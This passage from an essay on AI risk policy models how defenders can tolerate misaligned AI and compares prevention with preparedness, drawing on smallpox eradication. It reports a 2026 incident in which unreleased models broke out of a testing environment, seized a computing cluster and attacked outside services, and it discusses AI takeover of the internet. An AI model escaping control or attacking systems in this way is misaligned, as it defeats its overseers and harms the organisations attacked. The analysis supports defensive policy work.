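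Whether defenders can tolerate a model's release depends heavily on the offence-defence ratio, *k*. Suppose people run a newly released model on 5% of the world's AI capability, and 2% of that use is hostile or out of control. The release then adds 0.1 percentage points to the attackers' share of capability. If *k* is 1, defenders who devote a tenth of their capability to defence can tolerate an attacking share of about 9%, so the release hardly affects them. If *k* is 100, they can tolerate only about 0.1%, and this one release uses all of it. The release could still be worthwhile if it led defenders to double their efforts before the attacks began.

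This suggests releasing models whose dangerous skills are ones defenders can respond to quickly, and withholding those that would help most with biological weapons. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. But the same model may be good at both software and biology. Developers can try to leave out the most dangerous skills, and Amodei mentions research on modular training as one promising way to make open models safer.

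He therefore wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too. People who want prevention could accept this for models well below superintelligence, but above that level they would object to closed models as well as open ones.

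In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) responded to Anthropic's statement by writing that the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it does have a commercial interest in whether open-weight models are restricted. So does Nvidia, which put the companies' letter together and sells the chips that open models run on.

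A developer could also give defenders early access and publish the weights later, though a few months' delay would help much more with software than with biology.

### Preventing attackers or preparing for them

When *k* is 100 and a tenth of aligned capability goes to defence, the tolerable share is about 0.1%. Halving *k*, perhaps with better vaccines or cleaner air, raises it to about 0.2%, as does doubling *s*. Prevention lowers the actual share without changing the tolerable one.

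Suppose the actual misaligned share is 0.3%, three times what the defenders can withstand.

| What changes | Actual share | Tolerable share | Does defence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.1% | No |
| Halve *k* | 0.3% | 0.2% | No |
| Double *s* | 0.3% | 0.2% | No |
| Halve the misaligned share | 0.15% | 0.1% | No |
| Halve *k* and double *s* | 0.3% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Halve *k* and the misaligned share | 0.15% | 0.2% | Yes |
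| Double *s* and halve the misaligned share | 0.15% | 0.2% | Yes |

None of the three improvements is enough alone, but any two are. This is the best argument for pursuing both goals at once.

The improvements may require different amounts of resources. Doubling *s* means diverting another tenth of aligned capability from ordinary work, and even devoting all aligned capability to defence would raise the tolerable share to only about 1%. Nobody knows what it would cost to halve *k* or the misaligned share, so a government can't use the model to decide how to divide its budget.

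A large amount of misaligned AI may also appear at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the misaligned share is 0.05%, an 8% chance that it is 0.15%, and a 2% chance that a leading company's model is misaligned and the share is 20%. With a tolerable share of 0.1%, the chance of disaster is 10%. Doubling *s* would make the 0.15% share tolerable and cut that chance to 2%, but doubling it again would not reduce the chance further. To withstand a 20% share by lowering *k* instead, defenders would have to reduce it from 100 to 0.4, so nearly all of the remaining risk has to be addressed by prevention.

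Some work serves both goals. Better security at AI companies keeps models from escaping and criminals from stealing them. Monitoring can catch a badly behaved model before deployment and find one that has escaped. A waiting period serves both goals if companies use it to test the new model and repair the software it could attack.

But the efforts also compete. Chips used to check a new model for hidden goals can't be used at the same time to look for software flaws, and only a limited number of people are good at either task. Defenders may want the next model quickly because it finds more flaws, while the people checking it want several more months. Releasing a model's weights can give many defenders access to it at once, but the model can't be withdrawn afterward.

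Political support may be the scarcest resource. A campaigner who tells voters that defence is hopeless strengthens the case for a ban but weakens the case for buying air filters, and an official who announces that the country is well defended does the opposite. Advocates can argue for both by saying that defence might fail but is still worth having. This argument is less stirring, but people accept the same reasoning about seat belts and speed limits.

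### When a misaligned system turns up

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed testing environment. According to Fist and Khan, the models took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei says every AI company should act as though this had happened to it. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

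Both sides would shut such agents down and tell the organisations they had attacked. They disagree about what to do next. Someone who wants to keep aligned systems stronger would repair the weaknesses the agents had used, improve the monitoring and keep the world's other AI systems running. Someone who wants prevention would be more inclined to stop training anything similar until researchers understood the cause. MIRI expects that nobody will be able to shut down the first misaligned superintelligence, so on its view, incidents with weaker systems may be the only warnings people can act on.

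The hardest choice is whether to suspend a model's other copies after some have escaped. Suppose one model does 40% of the world's AI work, *k* is 10, and a few of its copies, with 0.5% of the world's capability, have escaped. If people suspend the rest, the remaining aligned systems can hold off the escaped copies by using a tenth of their capability for defence. If the rest keep running and join the attack, the defence collapses. Suspending them is safer if there is any serious chance that they share the escaped copies' flaw.

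Suspending a suspect model works because other models can take over. If the suspended model did more than about half of the world's AI work, switching it off would leave too few defenders. Buterin's preference for many different systems is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't care how political power is distributed, because having many systems lets people turn off a suspect model without giving up their defences.

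The two sides might also treat the captured system differently. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and researchers could learn much from studying an escaped one on a sealed computer. Studying it this way seems reasonable if it is about as capable as today's systems. If it is a superintelligence, someone who holds the purity standard would want no copy kept anywhere, because a person who misjudged the seal might not be able to correct the mistake.

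### What each kind of strictness costs

The purity standard doesn't require anyone to know *k*. Estimates of *k* in biology are too rough to risk civilisation on. A ban on any misaligned superintelligence is also easier to state in a treaty than a limit of 0.1% on the misaligned share of world capability, which nobody can measure. Inspectors would still need a way to recognise a misaligned superintelligence, but they wouldn't have to work out how many the world can tolerate.

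The main drawback of zero tolerance is that someone who regards the first failure as the end has little reason to plan for what comes after it. If they are wrong and the first misaligned superintelligence is slower or clumsier than expected, people may die because nobody stockpiled masks or set up a way to disconnect infected data centres. A government can avoid this by aiming for zero tolerance while also preparing for failure, though its officials may find it awkward to ask for money for both.

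Zero tolerance can also discourage a company's employees from investigating odd behaviour too closely, if one confirmed case of misalignment would end its training programme. Independent evaluators with access to the company's systems would help, provided the company didn't choose them and couldn't dismiss them.

Tolerating some misalignment gives people a plan for failure and practice in carrying it out. Defenders learn from each small incident where they were weak. The weakness of this approach is that limits tend to rise. Suppose a government decides that a misaligned share of 0.1% is acceptable and then, under pressure from industry, raises the limit by a fifth each year. The limit will have doubled in four years, even though no single increase looked reckless.

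There are already hints of this at AI companies. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of the report and said Anthropic had delayed its releases. A company that gets used to running a model it considers too dangerous to release has already relaxed one limit, although keeping the model internal is better than releasing it.

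### Smallpox

Public health officials distinguish between controlling a disease, which means keeping cases acceptably low, and eradicating it everywhere. Smallpox is the best example of eradication. In 1967, when it still infected more than ten million people a year, the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against it. Health workers vaccinated whole populations, searched for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

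The smallpox campaign reached zero cases largely by getting very good at control, which was needed again almost immediately. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox, apparently from a laboratory in the building where she worked. She died, and her mother caught it and recovered. Health officials traced, vaccinated and quarantined their contacts, and the outbreak ended there. If the government had relied entirely on eradication and dismissed its contact tracers, the outbreak might have been much worse.

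Eradication, unlike control, also let countries stop vaccinating the public against smallpox, which saved money and spared people the vaccine's side effects. But most people alive today have no immunity as a result, so smallpox would be more dangerous now if it returned. Governments keep vaccine in reserve for this reason. A successful ban on superintelligence might similarly tempt people to let their defences lapse, and the first violation would then do more harm.

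Both goals are probably harder to achieve with AI than they were with smallpox. Smallpox caused a distinctive rash, had no animal hosts and left survivors immune, whereas a misaligned AI can look exactly like an aligned one. The eradication campaign could also fail thousands of times before it succeeded, because an outbreak in one village didn't threaten everybody at once. If MIRI is right, we couldn't recover from a failure with superintelligence and try again.

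Disease eradication has another advantage that a ban on AI would lack. Hardly anyone wanted smallpox to survive, and after 1980 keeping it away mostly meant guarding the remaining laboratory stocks. But companies expect large profits from more capable AI, and even after every dangerous system was gone, anyone with enough chips and know-how could build another. Inspectors would have to keep stopping people who had good reasons to try, year after year.
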